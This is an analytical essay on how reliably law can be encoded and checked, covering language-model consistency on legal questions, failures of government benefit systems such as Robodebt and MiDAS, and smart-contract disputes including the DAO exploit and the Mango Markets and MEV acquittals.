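Training can make a model's answers depend more on legally decisive facts. In *JPO* (2026), legal experts altered one decisive fact, such as the quantity of a drug, in each of 500 criminal cases. After special legal training, a model changed its answer in the expected direction 83 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent before. *JPO* presents this as evidence that the written reasoning drives the predictions. It seems to be better evidence that the facts drive them, since a model could respond correctly to a changed fact and still write its reasons after settling on an answer.

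An auditor can use these tests too. For the lunch conversation, the auditor could change the clause to cover only written information and ask the model again. If the model still says the agreement covers what the engineer said, its answer did not depend on the clause it quoted.

### The same question asked again

Language models can give different answers when asked the same legal question repeatedly. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on 500 questions from US appeals on which the judges had split, asking each model every question 20 times with settings meant to remove randomness. Claude 3.5 named different winners across the 20 runs on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent.

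A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found none of the analyses unsound. The models had weighed the arguments differently. These are old models and hard cases, and some instability is reasonable because the law leaves the question open. But an auditor who saw only one answer from each pair would have had no reason to reject it, and no way to tell from it that the model might have reached the opposite conclusion.

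A model's answer to a legal question can also depend on how the question is worded. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, each phrased nine ways. One dispute was over whether a GPS device counts as a car "accessory". The models gave the same answer to all nine phrasings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

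The test behind that result was harsher than it looks, because some phrasings contained double negatives, which also confuse people, and many of the models were small. GPT-4, which matched ordinary people's judgements best, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine phrasings in 68 of the 138 disputes. Even that is poor consistency for a tool meant to find a word's ordinary meaning. A party with a stake in the outcome could keep rewording the question until the model gave the answer that party wanted. In tests by Sadhu and colleagues, a paraphrase that left the legal question unchanged altered 13.8 to 23.3 percent of the verdicts in human rights cases.

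Newer models also respond to how well each side argues. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had models argue 15 split appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland before other models acting as judges. They assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each would win about half the time if skill made no difference. With GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as judges, the most successful advocate beat the least successful in roughly 66 to 79 percent of cases. Some of this effect is appropriate, because a judge should be open to a better argument, but it also means that the same facts and law can lead to a different result if one party has a better advocate.

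An encoding avoids this variation, but it can be consistently wrong. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that when the US judge Kevin Newsom asked a language model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", he assumed that there was one right answer. A coder who encodes one meaning makes the same assumption for every later case. Asking a model 20 times exposes some of the disagreement about what the word means, which isn't visible in the finished code.

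### What people can do with written reasons

According to Suttle and Lillis, a fair hearing in administrative law includes the right to present a case, to answer the material that the decision rests on, and to receive a reasoned decision that deals with the parties' arguments. Written reasons serve all of these. If the supplier loses because "speech is a way of disclosing information", he can reply that the engineer was talking to someone else, and a court on appeal can accept his reply or uphold the result on another ground. He can contest a proof only if someone shows him the assumption *A* in words he can understand.

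These benefits remain to some extent even if the stated reasons did not produce the model's decision. An appeal court checks whether a judge's stated reasons support the decision, and can do so without knowing what the judge privately thought. Unfaithful reasoning is a more serious problem when someone uses it to predict what an agent will do next, and a claim of verified compliance is meant to support that kind of prediction.

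Reading every output takes a long time, however. Suttle and Lillis noticed that models sometimes named a winner that contradicted the reasoning they had just given. They did not correct for this, because they would have had to re-examine 24,000 outputs. At five minutes each, that would take 2,000 hours, or about one working year. An auditor can read a sample instead, but would then miss most of the rare errors.

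### Formal steps with argued assumptions

The two kinds of audit can be combined. A record of the decision about the lunch conversation might look like this:

| Step | Basis | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement covers all disclosed information | Quotation from the clause | A lawyer compares the formula with the text |
| Saying something in the other party's hearing discloses it | An argument in prose, with any relevant cases | A lawyer, the parties and, if necessary, a court |
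| The agreement covers what the engineer said | Follows from the two lines above | The solver |

The supplier can see which line to challenge, and the solver guarantees that the conclusion depends only on premises in the record. If a court later rejects the second line, the company can search its records for every decision that relied on it, whereas with ordinary memos someone would have to reread them all.

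Wang and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a method for finding the lines that need an argument. When a solver returns "neutral", it would search for the smallest set of additional assumptions that would change the answer to yes or no, and a lawyer would review only those. This would use the lawyer's time well, but someone must choose which assumptions the solver may add, because otherwise it could simply assume the conclusion.

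The method would not reveal an assumption built into a term, so one precaution is to settle the terms first. Amrollahi and colleagues gave each body of rules a fixed vocabulary, which they sketched by hand, expanded with a language model and then edited. A lawyer could review such a list once and ask whether "disclosed" includes things that someone overheard.

*EconCSLib* (2026), a library of economics research in Lean, has a working version of the side-by-side record. Its review page shows each statement from a paper next to the Lean version and an English version that an AI model wrote from the Lean code without seeing the paper. The library stores who approved the match and when, along with a digital fingerprint of the approved text so that later changes to the statement can be detected. Its developers still call this comparison the main bottleneck. The errors they find include statements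 that assume facts the proof should have established, and *A* could be added to an encoding of the contract in the same way.

A combined record saves an auditor more work when fewer of its lines need an argument. A tax calculation may have one or two such lines among hundreds, so a lawyer can concentrate on those. In a dispute over whether a taxpayer had a "reasonable excuse", the argued line is almost the whole case, so auditing the record is much like auditing a written opinion.

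## How encoding errors surfaced in government tax and benefit systems

Governments used encoded law to decide benefit claims long before anyone proposed using it for AI agents, and courts, auditors and public inquiries have since examined several of these systems. Five well-known failures, in the United States, Australia, Britain and the Netherlands, began at different steps between the legal text and the system's behaviour. The shortest lasted nearly two years, and most continued long after people began complaining.

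### Rules the programmers got wrong

In September 2004 Colorado introduced the Colorado Benefits Management System. County workers type in an applicant's details, and the system works out whether they qualify for food aid, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) counted more than 900 incorrect rules that programmers had put into the system by April 2007. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer if they exceeded income and asset limits that were in neither federal nor state law. Another refused food aid to people with drug convictions, although Colorado law allowed them to receive it.

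The system also had workers ask applicants whether they were "beggars", a word that, as Escher and colleagues point out, appeared in no legal text or official guidance. A reviewer who only checks that the code includes each provision of the statute will miss an invented rule like this. To find it, the reviewer must trace each line of code back to a provision. If the programmers had placed each paragraph of the law above its code, as Catala's developers recommend, they would have had no legal text to place above this question.

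Lawyers for benefit recipients sued Colorado in 2004. In 2008 the state repaid the federal Department of Agriculture $9.4 million for errors in processing food aid, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). The wrong rules probably do not account for all of that sum. A moderately complex application could require a county worker to go through 80 screens and copy data between them by hand.

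The system still has serious faults. A 2023 state audit found problems in 90 percent of the Medicaid notices it sampled and attributed wrong dates to "flaws in system design," according to a news report on ArcaMax. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the CBMS* (2025) reports that some letters both approved and denied benefits, and that more than 85 percent of people who lost benefits for failing to provide information never learned what information the state wanted. Deloitte, the contractor, gave the state a $5 million credit. In 2026 the Colorado General Assembly ordered a redesign that replaces the technology with modules built on open standards and keeps the state in charge of them.

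Michigan law punished an unemployed worker for fraud only if she had intentionally given false information or concealed something, but the code the state used to detect fraud left out the requirement of intent. The penalty could be four times the money involved. The state's unemployment agency began using the program, called MiDAS, in October 2013. According to claimants in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, MiDAS spread a worker's pay for a quarter evenly over every week of the quarter, so someone who lost her job halfway through seemed to have earned wages while unemployed. They said the agency then sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account she had stopped using, and the program found that she had committed fraud if she did not answer within ten days.

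With *p* for the claimant, the law and the code compare roughly as follows:

Law: FalseStatement(*p*) ∧ Intended(*p*) → Fraud(*p*)

Code: Discrepancy(*p*) ∧ ¬Answered(*p*) → Fraud(*p*)

Spreading the pay could create a discrepancy even when the worker had told the truth, and her silence did not show intent if she had never seen the questions. Lawyers for claimants sued in 2015, and the agency stopped the fully automatic findings that year. It later reviewed 40,195 of them and concluded that about 85 percent were wrong. The state refunded roughly $21 million and agreed in 2022 to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. State law now forbids the agency from finding fraud based only on a discrepancy identified by a computer, and an employee has to examine the facts.

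### An unlawful policy, coded faithfully

Australia's Social Security Act 1991 makes many benefits depend on the recipient's income in each fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services started a scheme to recover past overpayments, which became known as Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on the conduct of six people involved, describes the calculation. The department took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it equally among the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what she had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, it invited her to prove that she had not under-reported. If she could not, it demanded repayment.

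Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 for the year. In the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing and claims benefits, and she reports everything correctly. Averaging her income over the year gives 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden 13 × 1,000 = A$13,000 of income while claiming benefits.

The size of the debt depends on how the benefit falls as income rises. Suppose for simplicity that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. With an income of A$1,000, she would be entitled to 600 − 0.50 × (1,000 − 100) = A$150.

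| Each fortnight on benefit | Using her actual income | Using the average |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$150 |
| Benefit received | A$600 | A$600 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$5,850. Averaging can also understate a real debt. If she had claimed benefit in a fortnight when she was working and hidden the A$2,000, she would owe the whole A$600, but averaging would still give A$450.

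The tax records in this example are accurate, but they don't show the woman's income in a particular fortnight, which the Act requires. Only she could supply that figure, perhaps from old payslips, since the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year. A lawyer quoted by the Law Society Journal explains that officials had to be satisfied about income in a particular past fortnight, and a yearly average was not enough for that. Before Robodebt, officials had used averaging "relatively seldom", usually with the recipient's agreement.

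The scheme produced hundreds of thousands of wrong debts. It was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but it continued until November 2019. Tribunals rejected averaging in many individual cases during those years, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A Federal Court test case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato, finally led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, as Austaxpolicy explains. The government cancelled the averaged debts and settled a class action, in a deal worth more than A$1.8 billion according to Witt and colleagues. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

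The official record does not support Witt and colleagues' claim that the legal errors behind the debts were "inadvertently encoded in the system". The Department of Social Services had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, but the proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing that proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated in 2017 and concluded that the scheme was lawful. The Commission cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct. The programmers seem to have encoded the unlawful policy that officials gave them.

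### A regulation applied as written

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. The amount changes monthly with the claimant's earnings, and each monthly assessment period starts on the same day of the month as her entitlement first began. Regulation 54 of the Universal Credit Regulations 2013 bases the calculation on "the actual amounts received in that period".

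The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) dealt with paydays that fall at a weekend. Employers usually pay early when this happens, so someone whose assessment period starts on her payday can receive two salaries in one period and none in the next. According to a table in the judgment, a claimant whose payday and start date both fell at the end of the month would have received two salaries in three of the 12 periods of 2018, and none in four.

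This costs her money as well as making her income erratic. Claimants with children may earn a fixed amount, the work allowance, before their benefit falls. Let *B* be the maximum benefit, *E* the earnings counted in the period and *W* the work allowance. The award is then:

Award = *B* − 0.63 × max(0, *E* − *W*)

In 2018, *W* was £192 for a single parent who also received help with rent. Take a claimant with a maximum benefit of £950 and a salary of £800:

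| Salaries counted | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each period | £566.96 | £566.96 | £1,133.92 |
| Both in the first | £62.96 | £950.00 | £1,012.96 |

She loses £120.96, which is 63 percent of the allowance she could not use in the second period. Four such losses a year add up to about £484, close to the £500 that Danielle Johnson, one of four mothers who brought the case, said she was losing. Others fell behind with their rent and relied on food banks. Claire Woods turned down a promotion because of the problem, which her sister did not have because her assessment period began on the 15th of the month.

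Two courts disagreed about whether the government had misread its own regulation. The lower court held in 2019 that the words "based on" allowed an adjustment when a salary belonged to a different period. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading, partly because the regulation was meant to let a computer calculate awards without an official's judgement. But it held that the minister's refusal to make an exception for these claimants was irrational, and therefore unlawful. Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, blames the double counting on the design of the computer system. On the appeal court's reading, though, the system applied the regulation correctly and the regulation itself was at fault.

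Some employers made the problem worse by reporting the actual payday when they paid early. The tax authority's guidance told them to report the contractual payday instead. If they had all followed it, claimants with a contractual payday on the last day of the month would not have had the problem.

The problem may have affected 85,000 people. Officials told the court that fixing it would mean either rebuilding the calculator, which would cost at least £7.35 million, or making each correction by hand, which would take about an hour and a half of staff time. Lady Justice Rose did not accept that the program could not be modified to recognise a salary that had arrived a day early. Later in 2020 the government amended the regulations so that officials can move a monthly salary to another assessment period. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned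 Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) estimates that the problem affected less than 1 percent of recipients in work.

In *Pantellerisco v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2021), the Court of Appeal heard the case of a woman whose employer paid her every four weeks. Most of her assessment periods therefore contained only 28 days' pay, which left her just below the earnings level that would have exempted her from a cap on benefits. This looks almost as arbitrary as Johnson's problem, but the judges held that it was not irrational, a ruling that a coder could not have predicted from the text of regulation 54.

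### A harsh reading that the courts accepted

Dutch parents can claim an allowance for most of their childcare costs and pay the rest themselves. For years, the tax authority interpreted the law to mean that a parent who could not show that she had paid her whole share was entitled to nothing. If childcare cost €12,000, the allowance covered €10,000, and the parent could prove only €1,800 of her €2,000 share, the authority could reclaim the full €10,000. Parents lost their appeals because the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this interpretation until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could take the circumstances into account.

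Software had a smaller part in this affair than in the other four. A risk model helped to select claims for checking, but officials examined the files and judges upheld the results. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Parents' lawyers, the national ombudsman, journalists and a few members of parliament brought the affair to light. A parliamentary inquiry called it an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

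### Where each system failed

| System | Main fault | Link | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Invented and mistaken rules | Encoding | At least 2004 to 2007, with faulty notices in 2023 |
| Michigan | No test of intent, and pay spread over weeks without work | Encoding and facts | 2013 to 2015 |
| Robodebt | Officials replaced the Act's fortnightly test with an average | Interpretation and facts | 2015 to 2019 |
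| Universal Credit | The regulation lacked an exception that rationality required | Legal sources | 2013 to 2020 |
| Dutch childcare | An all-or-nothing reading that the highest court later abandoned | Interpretation | Years, until 2019 |

Only Colorado's failure came mainly from programmers' mistakes. Michigan's is harder to classify, because the agency may have approved leaving out the test of intent as a policy, in which case the programmers encoded that policy faithfully. Wrong data contributed to Britain's failure but were not the main cause. In Australia, the data were correct, but the system used them to answer the wrong question.

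A lack of human review only partly explains these failures. MiDAS decided cases without human review, and Robodebt greatly reduced the checks that staff had done before. But officials and judges reviewed the Dutch parents' files, which did not help because they applied the same rule. Appeals heard by a person can also fail. Citron warns that hearing officers tend to presume that computer systems are infallible, and that people cannot defend themselves without meaningful notice of the reasons for a decision. The Colorado letters, for example, did not say which information was missing.

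### Whether the law was the obstacle

Nine hundred wrong rules are good evidence that programmers often change the law when they translate it into code. Escher and colleagues use several of these failures to argue this, and Citron writes that programmers "inevitably" do so. People often cite the failures as evidence that law is hard to encode, but the wrong rules are weaker evidence for that, since some of the rules were simple. To follow the law on cancer patients, for example, a coder needed only to leave out a limit.

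Robodebt, perhaps the most famous of the five, is a poor example of law that is hard to encode. A program can compare two fortnightly incomes in one line of code. The department had annual figures for everyone, but getting fortnightly ones would have meant asking employers or recipients, which is slow and expensive. Escher and colleagues themselves report that later assessments traced the scheme's design to a wish to be "tough on welfare" and to cut spending. Clerks could have carried out the same unlawful policy by hand, though more slowly.

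Michigan's law does support the sceptics, because a program cannot determine from payroll records whether a worker meant to deceive. The agency substituted something the program could measure. This mistake was avoidable, since a coder could have left intent as an input for an official to decide, but a fully automated system could not have applied the law correctly.

Johnson's case suggests a different worry, that a legislature can make law easier to encode by removing considerations a fair decision needs. Even a faithful encoding will then lack them. The government wrote regulation 54 so that a computer could apply it, and leaving out the question of which month a salary belonged to made the rule easy to code. Claimants suffered as a result, and the appeal judges then treated the aim of automation as a reason to read the regulation strictly.

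### How people compare

Human officials make mistakes too, and replacing a program with caseworkers may not reduce the number of wrong decisions. Michigan offers the closest thing to a direct comparison. The agency reviewed both the fraud findings that MiDAS made alone and 22,589 others in which staff had taken some part. About 44 percent of the findings involving staff were still wrong, compared with about 85 percent of the automatic ones, so human involvement seems to have helped. The comparison is rough, because nobody assigned the cases at random and the staff could see what the program had flagged.

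Encoding errors are difficult to isolate in ordinary administrative figures. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that states' overpayments and underpayments of food aid together amounted to 10.93 percent of benefits paid in the 2024 financial year, but caseworkers, applicants and software all contributed to those errors. No country appears to have run the same benefit with and without an encoding and counted the errors in each.

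A mistake in a shared program applies everywhere the program is used, but it is also easier to reverse. Colorado's incorrect rule on cancer patients applied in every county. Australia could cancel all the debts that relied on income averaging because they had the same cause.

### Which failures a proof would have caught

Trying to prove that Colorado's program matched a specification taken directly from the law would have exposed its limits for cancer patients, because a solver would have produced a patient who qualified under the law but whom the program refused. Checking the notices would not have needed a legal specification. The state could have required that no letter both approve and deny the same benefit for the same person and month, and an engineer could have tried to prove that the program met that requirement.

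Michigan is the strongest case for formal methods among the five. The requirement "no finding of fraud without a recorded finding of intent" fits on one line, anyone can compare it with the statute, and MiDAS violated it. A gate that enforced this requirement would have blocked all the automatic findings. It could not have ensured that the recorded findings of intent were correct, and the 44 percent error rate suggests that many would have been wrong.

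For Robodebt, an engineer could have written the Act's requirement as follows, where *p* is a recipient and *f* a fortnight:

Debt(*p*, *f*) > 0 → ActualIncome(*p*, *f*) > ReportedIncome(*p*, *f*)

A solver would have refuted this at once with a counterexample like the woman who worked for half the year. An engineer could also have made it provable by assuming that everyone earns the same amount every fortnight. Either result would have identified the flaw precisely, but officials already had legal advice about it. A formal analysis might have helped the Cabinet committee or the Ombudsman, who did not have all the information, but the officials who withheld the legal advice could have withheld the analysis too.

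The British and Dutch systems would have passed a formal check against their rules. Until June 2020, an engineer could have proved that Universal Credit followed regulation 54, and the appeal court would have agreed with the engineer's reading. Until October 2019, a proof that Dutch repayment demands followed the all-or-nothing rule would have matched the decisions of the country's highest administrative court. A different check might have revealed the problem in Britain. Someone could have used a solver to test whether two claimants with the same salary, rent and children could receive different totals over a year because they had applied on different days. It would have found a pair like Woods and her sister. The regulation allowed that difference, so a person would still have had to decide that it was unacceptable.

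## Treating the code as the law: smart contracts and the DAO

Anyone who suspected that Colorado's benefits program was wrong could compare its rules with a statute. Some software developers have tried to make that kind of comparison unnecessary. If the parties to a deal agree that a program is their whole agreement, there is no other text for a programmer to mistranslate.

### Smart contracts and two meanings of "code is law"

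A smart contract is a program that holds money or other digital assets and pays them out when its conditions are met. Nick Szabo, who introduced the term in the 1990s, compared it to a vending machine, which exchanges a drink for a coin without anyone having to keep a promise. Most smart contracts now run on a blockchain, a ledger of transactions that many computers copy and check so that no single owner can rewrite it. The best-known blockchain for smart contracts is Ethereum, which started in 2015. *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (Ethereum Blog, 2014) called smart contracts the simplest form of decentralized automation and criticized the field for using terms that nobody in it could define.

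Suppose a buyer puts $500 into a smart contract that pays the seller if the courier's records show delivery by Friday and otherwise refunds the buyer. *Blockchains, smart contracts, decentralised autonomous organisations and the law* describes refunds of this kind as "automated justice". But if the parcel arrives on Thursday with a broken vase inside, the program still pays the seller, because it can only follow its instructions and they don't cover damage. A court would fill that gap in a written contract with the general law of sales.

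The phrase "code is law" comes from the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who used it in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) to describe how software regulates behaviour. A website that requires a password controls who enters, much as a locked door does. Lessig listed code alongside law, social norms and markets as constraints on people. He worried that the companies writing the code were making choices about privacy and free speech without public oversight.

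Lessig's description gives people a reason to bring code under the law, but some blockchain developers later turned it into a principle for keeping the law out. Under this principle, whatever a smart contract does is the correct result, and nobody may appeal to a court or to what its programmers intended.

### The DAO

In 2016, developers at the German company Slock.it created an investment fund called The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization". Gerard's *The DAO* describes it as a distributed venture capital firm. Members bought tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on which projects to finance. The fund had no conventional management, and a smart contract held its money.

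According to Law360's *Avoiding Smart Contract Conflicts Despite Ambiguity* (2020), the fund's terms said that descriptions on the website did not modify the code, and that in any conflict between an explanation and the code, the "DAO's code controls and sets forth all terms of The DAO Creation". More than 11,000 people agreed to these terms and put in over $150 million.

A member who disagreed with the others could leave and take her share. The function that handled withdrawals paid out the money before it updated her balance. The recipient could be another program, which could call the function again as soon as the money arrived.

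For example, suppose a fund holds 100 ether, of which 10 belong to the attacker. Her program makes three calls, each before the previous one has finished:

| Step | Attacker's recorded balance | Left in the fund | Attacker has received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| First call pays out | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Second call pays out | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Third call pays out | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| The three calls finish and set her balance to zero | 0 | 70 | 30 |

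If the function had set the balance to zero before paying, the second call would have paid nothing. Programmers already knew about this type of bug. Five days before the attack, one of Slock.it's founders had announced that it put none of the fund's money at risk.

On 17 June 2016, someone used the flaw to take about 3.6 million ether. JD Supra's *Funds Talk* (2017) notes that the ether was worth roughly $50 million and that the fund had not yet financed any project. The ether went into a new "child" fund, where a waiting period of about four weeks kept the attacker from spending it.

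The next day an open letter appeared in the attacker's name, though nobody has shown that the attacker wrote it. Its writer claimed to have studied the code, found a feature that rewarded members for leaving, and used it. The writer also cited the fund's terms and threatened legal action against anyone who tried to take the ether back.

The argument is strong if the terms mean what they appear to mean. The code allowed the withdrawals, and members had agreed that no other text could override it. A lawyer might answer that "The DAO Creation" referred only to the sale of tokens, so the clause didn't cover later withdrawals, but that answer requires interpreting an English sentence, which the clause was supposed to make unnecessary.

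Volunteers then used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach. The code accepted both sets of transactions, which did much the same thing. People called one a theft and the other a rescue because of what they believed each side meant to do with the money.

### Changing the ledger

Ethereum's developers first proposed software that would freeze the stolen ether, but dropped the idea after finding a security problem in it. They then proposed moving the ether from The DAO and its child funds into a new contract from which token holders could claim refunds. In an online poll weighted by holdings, about 87 percent supported the change, but holders of less than 6 percent of all ether took part.

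The change took effect on 20 July 2016. Most of the people running Ethereum's computers installed the new software, and the members could recover their money. Abegg (2016) describes positions in the debate ranging from "code is law" and an unchangeable ledger to asking Ethereum's miners and developers what to do. He complains that few people had discussed what a smart contract can actually do.

A minority refused the new software and continued the old ledger as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's withdrawals still stand. They reasonably argued that if a majority can undo one result because it seems unfair, everyone who relies on a smart contract also depends on the majority's opinion of it. Other networks have since made the same choice as Ethereum. Gnosis Chain, for instance, changed its ledger to recover $9 million after a hack (DL News, *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets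 exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*).

The split also made it less clear what "the code" refers to. People changed the software underneath The DAO's program and the balances it depended on, but not the program itself. Afterwards, two ledgers each followed their own rules exactly. Someone who says that the code decides the outcome still has to choose a ledger, and the code doesn't determine which one. Grimmelmann argued in 2019 that smart contracts are ambiguous because what they do depends on which software a community agrees to run.

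### Compliance by definition

If the program is the only standard, checking compliance is easy. Let Executed(*x*) mean that the smart contract carried out transaction *x*. Then:

Complies(*x*) ↔ Executed(*x*)

If the code is the law, every transaction on the ledger complies with it, including the DAO attacker's. The program is its own specification, so there is no gap between the two. For the same reason, a finding of compliance does not rule out anything the program can do.

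To rule out the attack, an engineer would need a separate requirement. One candidate, for every member *m*, is:

Withdrawn(*m*) ≤ Share(*m*)

An attempt to prove that The DAO met this requirement would have failed, and a solver could have produced a series of calls like those in the table. But the requirement came from what members thought an investment fund was for, not from the code. Without some such expectation, nobody could call paying before updating the balance a bug.

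The members expected this even though they had agreed to defer to the code. Perhaps many had never read the terms, and few could have understood the program. Ethereum's developers understood it much better, and many of them supported the refund too.

### Regulators and civil courts

No court has ruled on whether the attacker stole the ether. But courts and regulators have since dealt with several disputes in which somebody relied on what a program allowed. They have generally started with a concept from existing law, such as a security, a mistake or a false statement, and treated the code as evidence of whether the facts fit that concept.

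The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated The DAO and reported in July 2017 that its tokens were securities. Under a test from the 1940s, people who invest in a common venture and expect profits from other people's managerial efforts are buying an investment contract, which is a type of security. The Commission decided that members had relied on the fund's founders and related parties, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Speaks Traditionally on Fintech Capital Raising* (2017), so the offer should have been registered. It did not bring charges. Its press release explained that whether something is a security depends on economic realities "regardless of the terminology or technology used" (SEC, 2017). The members' agreement about the code could not have changed this, because US securities law voids any term by which a buyer gives up its protections.

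The party that relied on the program fared better in *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an algorithm. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine cut the exchange off from outside prices. When B2C2's algorithm lacked market data, it used a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the real price. Quoine's software automatically bought ether at that price for customers whose positions it was closing. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its own terms made completed orders irreversible.

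The court held by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract. Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake, a defence that depends partly on whether the other side knew about the mistake. Because an algorithm that always gives the same output for the same input has no knowledge of its own, the majority asked what its programmer had known or believed when he wrote it. He had not expected anyone to trade at that price by mistake. The dissenting judge would have allowed Quoine to reverse the trades, because any reasonable trader who saw the prices would have realised at once that something had gone wrong.

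B2C2 won because of an English sentence in the terms and the judges' view of a programmer's state of mind. The software alone could not settle which result should count, because Quoine's software had carried out both the trades and their reversal. Supporters of "code is law" can still welcome the ruling, since the trades stood.

The program in *Van Loon v Department of the Treasury* (2024) had no owner whom a court could hold responsible. The program, Tornado Cash, is a set of smart contracts that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. The Treasury sanctioned it in 2022 after North Korean hackers used it to launder money. The sanctions statute lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. A federal appeals court held that the Tornado Cash contracts that nobody could change or delete were not property, because nobody could own them or exclude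 others from using them.

The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and the following month the trial court ruled that they had been unlawful. This was a victory for people who want software that governments cannot control. But the appeal judges had based their decision on their interpretation of a statute, and they left it to Congress to decide whether to extend that statute.

### Two acquittals in New York

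Mango Markets was a trading platform that lent cryptocurrency through smart contracts. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of its token, MNGO. He then used the inflated value as collateral to borrow about $110 million, which prosecutors say he never intended to repay. He called it a legal trading strategy, but a jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024.

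In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud and vacated the two commodities convictions. He vacated those convictions because New York was the wrong place to try the charges, a reason unrelated to code (Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail, *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal*, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) notes that prosecutors could still pursue them again.

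Wire fraud requires a false representation, and the judge found none. The platform had no terms of service, and he saw no evidence that pressing a button labelled "borrow" included a promise to repay. Eisenberg had not lied about the market value of his collateral either, because the platform measured it automatically.

The prosecutors appealed. In a December 2025 brief described by DL News, they argue that "borrow" ordinarily implies repayment, and that the platform's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. They also compare Mango's algorithm to the software that banks use to approve loans. The user guide seems to be the strongest point against the acquittal, since it suggests that users had more information than the word on a button. The appeal appears to have been still undecided in early December 2026.

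Even if the acquittal stands, it doesn't establish that a trader may do anything a platform's code permits. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that Eisenberg also allegedly manipulated the token's price on other exchanges. The judge did not treat Mango's functions as relevant to whether that trading was lawful.

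The brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno made about $25 million in 12 seconds in April 2023, at the expense of automated traders. They ran Ethereum validators, which check transactions and take turns adding them to the ledger in groups called blocks. Trading bots look for pending purchases, buy the same asset first and sell it right after at a higher price. An intermediary program called a relay is supposed to hide the bots' transactions until a validator has committed to a block that contains them.

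The brothers offered purchases as bait. When the bots responded, the brothers' validator sent the relay a signed commitment with false entries, and the relay revealed the bots' transactions. The brothers then built a different block in which the bots still bought, but the brothers sold to them instead of buying, which left the bots with nearly worthless tokens.

A jury could not agree on a verdict in 2025. On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers because prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the false entries had no effect on how the relay behaved. That makes them a weak basis for fraud, even though they look like a material misrepresentation.

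Clarke accepted that the scheme may have gone against the spirit of the system's design. She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" (Toon, 2026, *Code is Law*). According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she also relied on the absence of a regulated market with rules against this conduct. She declined to say whether the brothers had acted morally or had committed crimes that prosecutors did not charge.

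This acquittal is probably final, because American prosecutors generally cannot appeal when a judge acquits after a jury has failed to reach a verdict. They can appeal in Eisenberg's case because the jury convicted him, and an appeal court could restore that verdict without another trial.

Prosecutors had argued that validators who depart from the expected "honest" behaviour deceive others. Toon reports that Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, feared this theory would let the government impose its own code of conduct on validators. The concern is fair, because a technical specification describes how a network should work and is not normally a promise by everyone who uses the network. But both judges relied heavily on the absence of other rules, so a court might rule differently if a platform had the same software and clear terms of use.

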